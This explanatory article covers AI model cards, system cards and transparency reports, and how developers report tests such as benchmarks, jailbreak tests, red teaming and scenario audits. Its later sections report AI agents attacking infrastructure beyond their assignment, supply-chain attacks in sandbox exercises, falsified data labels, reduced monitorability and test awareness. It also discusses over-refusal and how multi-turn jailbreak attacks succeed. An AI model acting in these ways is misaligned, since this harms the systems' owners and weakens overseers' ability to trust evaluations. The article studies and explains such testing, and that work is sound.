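# How AI Transparency Reports Document Testing Across Uses and Deployment Contexts

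## What are model cards, system cards and transparency reports?

Model cards, system cards and transparency reports are documents in which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems describe what a system is for, how they tested it and what they found. Researchers at Google, IBM and Meta developed the main formats between 2018 and 2022, and many developers have since adopted them, at first voluntarily. A model card covers a trained model, while a system card also covers the product around it. The term "transparency report" is looser and has several meanings.

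People read these documents to decide whether to build on a model, buy a product or regulate one. They need to know how the system will behave in a particular setting, with its own users and stakes, but the developer tested it in a different one. The first of these formats to catch on addressed this problem, and it worked best for models that did one thing.

### The model card

In machine learning, a model is a program that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. It argued that people learned about a model's systematic errors only after it was in use, and usually from those the errors affected. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face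 recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended use, meaning a use for which the developer offers the model, shapes four of the other sections. It determines who will encounter the model and under what conditions, and so which factors the card should cover. A factor is anything across which performance might vary, such as a person's age, the type of camera or the lighting. The intended use also affects the choice of metrics, because it determines which mistakes matter most. In surveillance, an example from Mitchell and colleagues, the people watching want few missed detections,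 while the people being watched want few false ones. The evaluation data must then include the relevant groups and conditions, and the developer reports results for each factor alone and for factors in combination, with separate figures for men, older people and older men, for example.

The paper's example is a smile detector, which sorts photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling. Its intended uses are adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing pictures to blind people and finding the smiling photos in a collection, with younger users particularly in mind. The card rules out emotion detection because the annotators labeled visible smiles without knowing what the people in the photos felt. Scores based on those labels therefore can't support a claim about emotion.

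Since the model works on faces, the relevant factors include gender, age, race and skin type, along with camera, lens, lighting and humidity. For metrics the card uses four error rates, which come from counting true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN), where "positive" means that the model reported a smile:

- The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling.
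- The false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), is the share of smiling faces that it misses.
- The false discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP), is the share of its reported smiles that are wrong.
- The false omission rate, FN / (FN + TN), is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

At a decision threshold of 0.5, all four of the model's error rates fell between 0.04 and 0.14, and the card gives 95% confidence intervals. A false discovery rate of 0.14 would mean that 14 of every 100 reported smiles were mistakes, which might be acceptable for a photo album. When Mitchell and colleagues broke the results down by age and gender, however, the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, and men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. They concluded that the model might be a poor choice for a diverse audience and most useful where finding a smile matters more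 than establishing its absence, as in an app that collects "fun moments". The high false discovery rate for older men also matters for another stated use, describing pictures to blind people, because a blind person who hears that her grandfather is smiling is more likely to be misinformed.

Even here, the chain is incomplete. The card lists race and skin type as relevant factors, but the researchers tested only age and gender because CelebA, the public set of celebrity photographs they chose as a proof of concept, had annotations for only those two. Celebrity portraits are also an odd substitute for the photos on an ordinary phone. The researchers acknowledge the first of these gaps in the card's caveats, so readers can at least see what was not tested, and they call for a better dataset that records skin type, camera and lighting.

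A second worked card covers the toxicity classifier from Perspective API, a service that scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic. The test inserted identity terms into template sentences, because real comments that mention certain groups are so often abusive that a model may learn to treat the mention itself as abuse. Version 1 of the classifier performed badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 performed more evenly across terms. Because results can change this way between versions, the paper recommends a new card with each release. The stated uses include supporting human moderators but exclude fully automated moderation. The classifier gives the same scores in both cases, so testing it alone cannot show whether a person reviews a comment before it is removed.

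### From model to system

That difference comes from the system, which consists of one or more models and whatever surrounds them, including the interface, tools, standing instructions, filters and people who check the output. A system's deployment context is the setting in which it runs, including its users, its safeguards and the consequences if it fails.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting AI systems as a whole a couple of months before the model card paper appeared. The paper came from IBM, which sold AI as a cloud service, and its example is a service that translates speech in one language into speech in another. Such a service may chain together speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis, each with its own model. Customers deal only with the finished service and often lack the expertise to judge its parts. Judging the parts would not be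 enough either, because a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe, and careful design can make a safe system out of unsafe components. A FactSheet therefore reports on the whole service, including the scenarios its supplier tested and how the service may respond to untested ones.

Arnold and colleagues modelled the format on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer vouches for its product based on its own tests. They wanted metrics and test conditions standardised because a supplier free to choose them may choose flattering ones.

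The term "system card" came into wider use through Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which introduced a pilot card for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Meta argued that the same kind of image classifier can help flag harmful content in one system and pick posts a person might enjoy in another. Readers could not tell from a model card for the classifier which of these it was used for. Meta later published 22 system cards for the recommender systems on Facebook and Instagram. These cards explain to users how their feeds are ranked, so they resemble user guides more than test reports. A separate proposal, *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (March 2022), used the same name for something stricter, a set of entries that internal or external auditors fill in after evaluating an automated decision system.

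OpenAI adopted the name for its release documents, which describe tests and safety measures. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* credits both earlier formats and counts use policies, access controls and monitoring as part of the system. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, separates improvements to the model from protections added around it, such as classifiers that check a user's request. By April 2026, OpenAI applied those protections at several stages. *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes classifiers that screen the text of a request before an image is generated, others that screen pictures the user uploads, and a final check of the finished image before the user sees it. Testing the image model alone would therefore record pictures that no user of the product receives, while testing the whole product would reveal little about the same model in another company's app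 with different filters or none.

### Uses the developer did not intend

People use AI systems in many ways that developers did not intend, and many of these uses are easy to predict. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, borrows a distinction from medicine in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). "On-label" uses are those the developer intended, and "off-label" uses are those the developer did not intend but could predict. NTIA expects a model card to cover both.

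Mitchell and colleagues proposed that model cards list out-of-scope uses, much like warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes out-of-scope uses as ones that people could easily confuse with the intended uses. Someone who uses the smile detector to gauge job applicants' enthusiasm has confused the two, probably in good faith.

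Other unintended uses are deliberate abuse, which developers tend to prohibit rather than warn against. OpenAI's *Sora 2*, a card for a video generator, lists bans on using a person's likeness without permission, on impersonation and fraud, and on content that sexualises minors. OpenAI adds that its safeguards catch some of this misuse, but that recognising other cases depends on context a filter may not have.

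A warning or ban shows what the developer would prefer, but not what happens when somebody ignores it. Arnold and colleagues conceded that a FactSheet cannot stop customers from doing so, "innocently or maliciously". Only testing can show what happens then, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested two evaluations for a model built for a workplace with a uniform population. The first uses data that match the staff, and the second uses data on people the model is likely to handle poorly, such as children, the elderly and others from outside the usual workforce. The second evaluation therefore covers an unplanned but foreseeable use.

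### When the intended use is almost anything

All of this assumes that a developer can say what its model is for. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) begins by noting that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, are already used in web browsing, voice assistants and coding tools. Such a model is general-purpose, meaning that one set of learned parameters serves many unrelated tasks.

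A model card can formally cover a general-purpose model, because Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended use as broadly as they like. But if the intended use is "general assistance", anyone might encounter the model, and the relevant factors include every language, age, trade and device. The most serious mistake might be a wrong date in a pub quiz or a wrong dose on a hospital ward, and no dataset can represent the typical case because there isn't one. Developers can still write something in each section of the card, but the stated use no longer helps determine which tests belong in it.

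The tests therefore have to come from another source, and one option is a list of abilities. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) presents a reporting format for general-purpose models and includes completed cards for several, among them a small language model called OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct. Its card has rows for knowledge, reasoning, math and instruction following. Under math, the model scored 85.1 on GSM8K, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of school-level word problems, and 32.5 on MATH, a harder one. A teacher who wants help with marking can learn from these scores that the model solves one sort of problem far more often than the other, but not whether it can spot a pupil's mistake.

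The other source is a list of dangers. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts to probe the model for risks. This is a sensible way to look for harm, but it doesn't start from the model's intended use.

Both habits can be fairly defended. No company could test every use of a general-purpose model, and measuring a broad ability gives a little information about many uses at once. But readers now have to infer from that ability how the model will perform in a particular use. Under the model card format, developers were expected to make that inference and document it.

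Documenting the system instead of the model also leaves gaps. Dhar and colleagues point out that FactSheets include questions about customer workflows and service monitoring, which depend on a particular deployment and may not apply to a general-purpose model evaluated by itself. They add that model cards never required developers to link each ability to a benchmark, a metric and a prompting method, and have no dedicated section for safety evaluations. A model's developer may not know how it will be deployed, and the company that deploys it may never have seen the tests. Documentation can be incomplete even when one company does both. In early 2024, NTIA found that Google had published a model card for PaLM 2, with intended uses and known limitations, but no equivalent document for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it.

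The section on factors, which connects a model's uses to its tests, seems to be the most neglected part of model cards. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared AI ethics guidelines with ten published model cards and three earlier studies of such cards. It consistently found information about data, training and performance, but few descriptions of what influences a model's accuracy, even though the original template gives these factors their own section. The sample is small, but half of the cards had been praised in earlier studies, which makes the gap more telling.

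### The senses of "transparency report"

A transparency report, in the general sense, is any published document in which a developer reports on an AI system, so model cards and system cards both qualify. One commenter quoted by NTIA used the term even more loosely, for an ongoing record of how responsible AI practice matures across the industry. But California law uses it for a specific document that certain developers must publish at release.

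The term "transparency report" has an older use among social media and other online platforms, whose reports typically cover the content they removed and the accounts they closed. The European Union requires such reports from large platforms. The reports have a mixed reputation. NTIA cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who has discussed them as "transparency theater", and argues that discretionary disclosure is less useful for accountability than disclosure on a standard form and a regular schedule.

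AI developers also publish reports on misuse and enforcement. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) cites a February 2024 report from OpenAI on disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* mentions "transparency reports" alongside moderation tools as something the company provides, so the term evidently does not refer to the card itself. A misuse report is based on what people did with a system after its release, so it can establish that a foreseeable abuse actually happened, which no test before release can do. But it covers only the abuse that the company detected, so readers cannot work out from the number of detected cases how often the safeguards failed.

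## How are current reports organised, and where does intended use appear?

A developer that can't derive its tests from a stated use needs another way to organise them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly group their safety evidence by what could go wrong. All three also briefly name uses that suit their newest models, but they mostly leave readers to work out which test results apply to which use.

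### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and documented it in a model card and a separate safety report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents in his newsletter thezvi, says the model card is 14 pages long and the safety report 217.

The contents pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) show how the company divided up the first 90 or so pages:

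| Part of the report | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and executive summary | 5–7 | 3 |
| Safety and security mitigations | 8–12 | 5 |
| Frontier safety: overview | 13–20 | 8 |
| Misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 21–32 | 12 |
| Misuse: cybersecurity | 33–39 | 7 |
| Misuse: harmful manipulation | 40–54 | 15 |
| Misuse safeguards | 55–62 | 8 |
| Loss of control: capability thresholds | 63–73 | 11 |
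| Loss of control: automation of AI research | 74–78 | 5 |
| Loss of control: overall risk | 79–89 | 11 |
| Loss of control: alignment assessment | from 90 | 3 or more |

All entries in this table from page 13 onwards belong to a single chapter on "frontier safety", which concerns the risk of severe harm from the most capable models. None of the chapter's headings names a product, an occupation or a kind of customer.

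The sections on cybersecurity and manipulation follow the same steps. Each starts with an overview and a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. Google then assesses Argon against a "critical capability level", a threshold beyond which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Each section then covers elicitation (efforts to get the model's best performance, so that the test doesn't understate the danger) and testing by outsiders, and ends with a conclusion.

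This order comes from company policy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes a process of identifying a risk, assessing it before mitigation, mitigating it, assessing what remains and finally making a "risk acceptance determination". The Argon report, which closely resembles the documentation behind a release decision, covers misuse in roughly that order, with 34 pages on the risks and then eight on the safeguards.

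The intended uses appear elsewhere. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presents the model as a tool for coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defence. The short model card also states the intended uses, which Mowshowitz sums up as "essentially, everything where more intelligence pays off".

That example is a joke about Google, but the company's standard wording is hardly narrower. The card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a smaller Google DeepMind model from August 2026, has an entry headed "Benefit and Intended Usage" just after the benchmark table. It recommends the model for "users, developers, and enterprises", which probably covers nearly everyone who could obtain it, and gives four examples of use: agentic workflows (tasks of several steps that the model carries out with tools), complex video reasoning, coding and enterprise workflows. The entry doesn't refer to any row of the table.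 One row reports a benchmark of biology research tasks, but biology isn't among the four examples. This isn't a contradiction, because Google introduces the examples with "some use cases include", but it looks as though nobody chose the tests and uses to match each other.

Cyber defence is the one advertised use of Argon with an obvious counterpart in the long report. However, the seven pages on cybersecurity come under misuse, and they assess how much Argon could help an attacker. Defenders can learn something from them, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. But defenders would also want to know how many flaws Argon misses and how many of its warnings are false, and there is less reason to measure either when assessing help to attackers.

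### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also split its September 2026 material on GPT-6 Astra into a system card and a shorter safety overview, which is organised as numbered findings. One finding is that OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against the wishes of its developer or user, whenever outside customers have Astra use tools. The system card adds that Astra's "monitorability", roughly how easily such monitoring can catch misbehaviour, is lower than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A section on alignment explains how the evaluations relate to Astra's training, and how far evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test) limits what they show.

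OpenAI describes Astra's strengths in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It claims the best results of any model in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The same paragraph reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems; 99% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to learn unfamiliar games; and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

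OpenAI puts uses and results side by side, which Google doesn't do in the Flash card. But none of the three scores comes from a test of office work, and "professional work" is probably what most paying customers want. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an independent site that compares the cards of 28 models, reports that Astra's business-process tests "still leave substantial work unfinished". An accounts department that relied only on the three scores would expect too much of Astra.

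The result closest to a real use is in the safety overview. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI offers this as evidence about alignment, but it is also evidence about coding agents. Another software company could make some use of it, allowing for differences in code, permissions and staff.

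### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic puts most of its material into one long document. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, opens with a summary that divides the tests into areas, starting with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling severe risks. The summary in the May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 starts the same way and lists the risks that the policy tests covered: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. The September card for two more capable models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives cyber evaluations their own entry in the summary.

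In the Opus 5 summary, the nearest thing to an intended use is Anthropic's list of improvements over Opus 4.8 in agentic coding, computer use, long knowledge-work tasks, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. A customer can guess the intended uses from this list, but a model can be better than its predecessor at a task such as bookkeeping and still be too unreliable to use for it.

Anthropic also runs a website, the Transparency Hub, that condenses its system cards into tables. According to an unofficial copy of the hub, the table for Claude Opus 4.7 has a row for "Acceptable Uses", which refers readers to the company's usage policy, and another for benchmarked capabilities, which refers them to section 8 of the system card. Acceptable uses differ from intended uses, because a usage policy sets out what customers may do and can permit many things that the model does badly. A reader who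 follows both references would have to work out how the benchmark scores relate to the permitted uses.

| Release | How the developer divides the safety evidence | Where it names uses | Results that bear on those uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | By severe risk, with similar steps under each | Announcement and short model card | Cyber tests, though they concern attackers |
| GPT-6 Astra | By numbered finding in the overview, by topic in the card | Announcement | Three scores beside six fields of work, and a simulation of coding tasks |
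| Claude Opus 5 | By evaluation area, starting with severe risk | Summary, as improvements over the last model | Capability benchmarks (in section 8 of the card for Opus 4.7) |

### Risk is the main principle, and product surface is a minor one

Developers do little to sort their tests by product, even though the same model behaves differently in a chat window and in a coding tool. According to Mowshowitz, Google's short card for Argon lists the places where the model is offered: the Gemini app, AI Mode for search, Antigravity, Google's business products and an interface for programmers. Anthropic's table for Opus 4.7 similarly has a row for "access surfaces". These lists show where customers can get the model but don't divide the test results by product. OpenAI comes a little closer by separating tool use by outside customers from its own internal use.

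Google separates some uses by giving them their own models. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists separate cards for audio, image generation, robotics and a model that operates a computer, so somebody building a voice assistant can start from a card about speech. Argon, however, has one model card for all the products it runs in.

Developers sort their reports by everyday failures as well as catastrophic ones. Mowshowitz reports that the summary of Google's long report also covers poor answers about health, hallucinations (confident false statements) and overreach, where a model continues with a task it cannot do. These headings still describe kinds of failure, so readers have to know which failure they are worried about before they can look it up.

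### Why sort by risk?

Reports are organised by risk mainly because the decision to release a model depends on risk. Mowshowitz quotes Google's conclusion that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three of Google's thresholds, which concern help with high-impact cyberattacks, information about biological weapons, and a model's ability to evade human oversight. Google says it added safeguards in response. Its report keeps each threat together with its threshold and tests, so a critic can check whether the evidence supports the release decision. If Google had split the biology results among tutoring, laboratory work and web search, the critic would have to gather them first.

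Organising a report by intended use also makes little sense for deliberate misuse. Somebody who wants to make a weapon will try whichever product has the weakest filters, regardless of what it is meant for. The developer needs to know the most help the model could give such a person, and one careful assessment of that is more useful than many partial ones.

Fixed risk categories also let developers use findings about one model to assess the next. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This argument requires Anthropic to have asked similar questions about both models.

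A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to document them all, but the developer could still say which tests support the uses it advertises. Google's announcement names three uses for Argon, and OpenAI names six fields for Astra. Neither company directs readers to the evidence for those uses. Google, for example, advertises Argon for enterprise knowledge work and could say which of its tests show that the model is good at it.

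### What a deployer has to do

An insurance company might want Argon to read claims letters and update customer records. It would want to know whether the model reads documents accurately, whether a dishonest claimant could hide instructions in a letter (a prompt injection), and whether the model stops when it lacks the information to continue.

Google has evidence relevant to all three concerns, but in different places. The benchmarks are in the short card. In its summary of the long report, Google describes improved resistance to prompt injection and, according to Mowshowitz, refers readers to section 6 for details. Google assesses the third concern, overreach, on page 92 under "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", within the alignment assessment in the section on loss of control. That placement is reasonable if the worry is an AI system that escapes human authority, but an insurer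 worried about wrongly closed claims is unlikely to look there.

Even after finding the right page, the insurer may not learn whether the model suits its work, because thresholds for severe harm are useful for deciding whether anyone should have a model but much less useful for deciding whether it suits a particular job. A model that falls below such a threshold may still make thousands of small, expensive errors, and a model that approaches a threshold in biology may be good at reading claims letters.

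It therefore makes sense to sort the body of the report by risk, but that doesn't rule out adding an index. Google could keep its chapters as they are and add to the short card a page that lists, for each advertised use, the relevant benchmarks, the likely failures and the page numbers of the tests. The index would also show where there was nothing to list, which may be partly why developers don't publish one.

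### A short card and a long report

Google used to publish little more than a short model card when it released a model. In 2025, Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had criticised the "meager" information about safety evaluations in the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google promised a more detailed technical report once the final version was fully available. That November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) included more about training data, distribution and intended uses. Google hoped this would help developers who build on its models to do so responsibly, so it sees them as the audience for this information.

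The 14-page card is a sensible document to give those people. In an hour they can learn where Argon is available, what Google recommends it for, how it scores on benchmarks and that its knowledge ends in March 2026. On safety, the card mostly gives conclusions. It says that red teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail, "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google set those thresholds for its own launch, and a hospital might need stricter ones. To find out, its staff would have to read the long report, which is written for people who already know what a critical capability level is.

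Specialists gain more from the split. Mowshowitz welcomed the 217 pages, having earlier called an OpenAI system card "stingy" beside Anthropic's "giant doorstops" in *GPT 5.5*. But he found Google's report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also complained that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. This is one reader's judgement, but if a full-time commentator struggles to interpret the scores, a hospital's purchasing department probably will too. Extra pages help only if they include the conditions of each test and a consistent comparison.

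OpenAI and Anthropic both summarise their long reports. OpenAI's overview gives the main findings to readers who are short of time. Free Systems labels its entry for Astra "28k words", apparently the length of the full card. Anthropic puts its summary at the front of the same file as the details, so readers can't easily get one without the other.

Separate documents can also become inconsistent as they are revised. Google's long report is dated October 2026, and Google DeepMind's index shows an update to the Argon card on 13 October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may revise its cards, for example to add new evaluations, so anyone who quotes a result should note the version. Even a small revision can matter. The only entry in the changelog of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card records that, six days after publication, Anthropic corrected a phrase in section 8.11.3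 from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Customers typically pay for each token, and a company that caps its agents at a million tokens would have taken the original wording to describe its own conditions, when the model in fact had no limit.

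## Which testing methods do developers report?

Developers report at least eight testing methods, from exam-style questions to staged break-ins. Apart from the token budget, most of the conditions behind a published score depend on the method. Methods differ in what the model receives, who or what grades its output, and what the final number means, so two percentages in the same system card may measure very different things.

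### Capability benchmarks

The developer gives the model each task in the benchmark, with the same instructions every time. If a task has one correct answer, a program compares the model's answer with an answer key. If the task is to write code, a program runs the code to see whether it works. A grader, often another language model, checks open-ended answers against a list of criteria. The developer then publishes the share of tasks the model got right, or its average score.

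HealthBench Professional, a benchmark for clinicians' use of AI, has open-ended answers. Longer answers tend to score better because they have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra scored 68.2 before the adjustment, with answers averaging 3,185 characters. The deduction is (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 × 1.47, or about 3.5 points, which leaves 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after the same adjustment, so Astra's lead isn't due to longer answers.

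This supports the claim that Astra handles these questions better than Sol. Astra's 64.7% score counts points on a rubric, not answers that are safe to act on, and an answer can earn most of the points but miss the one that matters to a patient.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench, little more than a year old, is approaching a "noise ceiling", and Astra and Sol both scored 95.5 on one variant. Contamination, where a model has seen the questions during training, can also inflate scores.

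### Refusing harmful requests, and answering harmless ones

Developers test a model with requests that violate their policy, along with harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a nurse asking how much of a painkiller is fatal. A grader, usually a model given that policy, judges each response. Developers publish one rate for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. Readers need both, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests.

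Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, working in the company's coding tool, refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards in its products. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped at the highest rate with benign security tasks and dual-use ones, which could serve defence or attack, but it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Either model could look like a plain improvement to a reader who saw only its better rate.

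Even a small over-refusal rate matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model catches every harmful request but wrongly refuses 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 100 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic claims that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 block about 55% fewer legitimate requests. In this example, that would reduce the 999 wrongful refusals to about 450.

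OpenAI measures "safe completion", which means that nothing in the response breaks its policies. A model can pass without refusing outright if it answers only the harmless part of a request. OpenAI built the main set of prompts around real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are far from typical. The results are therefore useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often customers will get bad answers.

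Tests that use single requests also miss harm that develops over a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper of 13 November 2026 in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

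### Jailbreak tests

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusal training. OpenAI tests for jailbreaks in two ways, both without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect its products. The static test uses a fixed set of hostile prompts, and OpenAI publishes the share that the model refuses. In the multi-turn test, an attacking program reads each answer and adjusts its next message. Graders then score whether the model's answers would meaningfully help with a harmful request.

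OpenAI found that Astra resisted both kinds of attack better than its earlier models did. The comparison on the static test is unfair, however, because OpenAI had instructed the attacking programs to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on the resulting prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check that Astra hadn't simply learned to resist the attackers used in its training. This makes the result for Astra itself more convincing.

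In the multi-turn test, the model passes only if it withstands every attempt by the attacker. If each attempt independently has a probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that chance is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100, so a company can report 99% resistance per attempt for a model that an attacker will usually break within 100 attempts.

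Jailbreak resistance can also decline between versions. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw this in the models it released that November and adjusted their refusal boundaries in response.

### Red teaming by people and by programs

In red teaming, testers try whatever prompts they think might break the system, rather than working from a fixed set. They give the developer a record of any attempt that succeeds, and the developer judges how serious it is. The developer usually publishes a list of weaknesses or a statement about how hard the system was to break.

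For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had its own staff, several outside organisations and participants in a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who find flaws) attack the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It concluded that breaking them is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". For Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which does not rule out less severe ones. How much a failure to find a jailbreak shows depends on the testers' skill, time and access, so readers need those details too.

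Programs can try far more attacks than people can. OpenAI has an automated red-teaming agent called GPT-Red, whose attacks it also uses in training. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models to check that the jailbreaks still fail. A program like GPT-Red is good at finding variations on known weaknesses. People are probably still more likely to come up with an entirely new attack, which developers can then add to the automated tests.

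### Dangerous-capability evaluations

These tests cover severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and Google organised its Argon report around them. Testers usually test the model without its normal safeguards and give it tools and repeated attempts, to get its best performance. The tasks range from answering expert questions to finding flaws in software made for practice. Programs or specialists score the results, and the developer compares the scores with a threshold it has set.

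The main result is often a judgement about that threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1. That conclusion depends on how Anthropic weighs those weaknesses, so outsiders can't check it from a single score.

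The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that inform each threshold decision from "additional informational assessments", which makes the decisions somewhat easier to follow.

Some of these tests use a model that customers never receive. Anthropic tested how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign by using a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which proved more capable than Opus 5. This is a sensible way to estimate what someone could do after defeating the safety training, but not what an ordinary user could get the released model to do.

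### Human uplift trials

An uplift trial measures people's performance with and without the model. Researchers assign some participants to use the model, while the rest have only ordinary resources, such as the internet. Everyone does the same task, and graders score the work against a rubric. The published number is the difference between the groups' scores, or their ratio.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which participants wrote plans related to biological weapons. Participants without the model scored 25% on average, and those who had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. This is good evidence that the model helped people write better plans, but weaker evidence about whether they could carry the plans out, since laboratory work takes manual skill and a plan that looks right to a grader can still fail in practice.

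The choice of participants also limits what a trial can show. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5 card that it thinks the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A trial on novices couldn't settle whether this is true, because experts with money and equipment need different help.

### Audits in simulated scenarios

Some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task, rarely show up in answers to direct questions, so developers stage situations in which a model could misbehave. A researcher writes the scenario, and the model works through it using tools, which may be real or simulated by another language model. A program or a grading model then checks the record for misbehaviour. Developers usually report the share of runs in which the tested model misbehaved.

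OpenAI designed one such test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. It then planted a second string in nearby infrastructure outside the assignment and counted how often the model tried to retrieve it. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

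OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, so the result is some evidence that Astra's better behaviour carries over to new situations. But the company warns that the test covers only two planted services and unusually difficult problems. A model that recognises that the test is staged may also behave better than it would elsewhere.

Anthropic also reports analyses of Mythos 5's internal activity. They suggest that when the model takes a reckless action to finish a user's task, it is aware that the action is transgressive. If this is correct, explaining the rules more clearly may not be enough to prevent such actions.

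### Testing by outside bodies

Outside testers may use any of these methods. They choose their own tests and reach their own conclusions, but the developer usually decides how long they can test and which version of the model they can use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to the summary in OpenAI's card, Astra carried out malicious actions, including supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) after AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly.

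AISI found that Astra sometimes attacks systems outside its assignment, at least in simulation, and that the wording of the instructions can change the rate thirtyfold. A reader who knew only OpenAI's own result from the planted strings might have concluded that Astra doesn't do this. AISI isn't sure how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated affected its behavior.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. Despite these large samples, Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model often recognised that it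 was being tested and the testing period was short. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this warning along with the favourable numbers.

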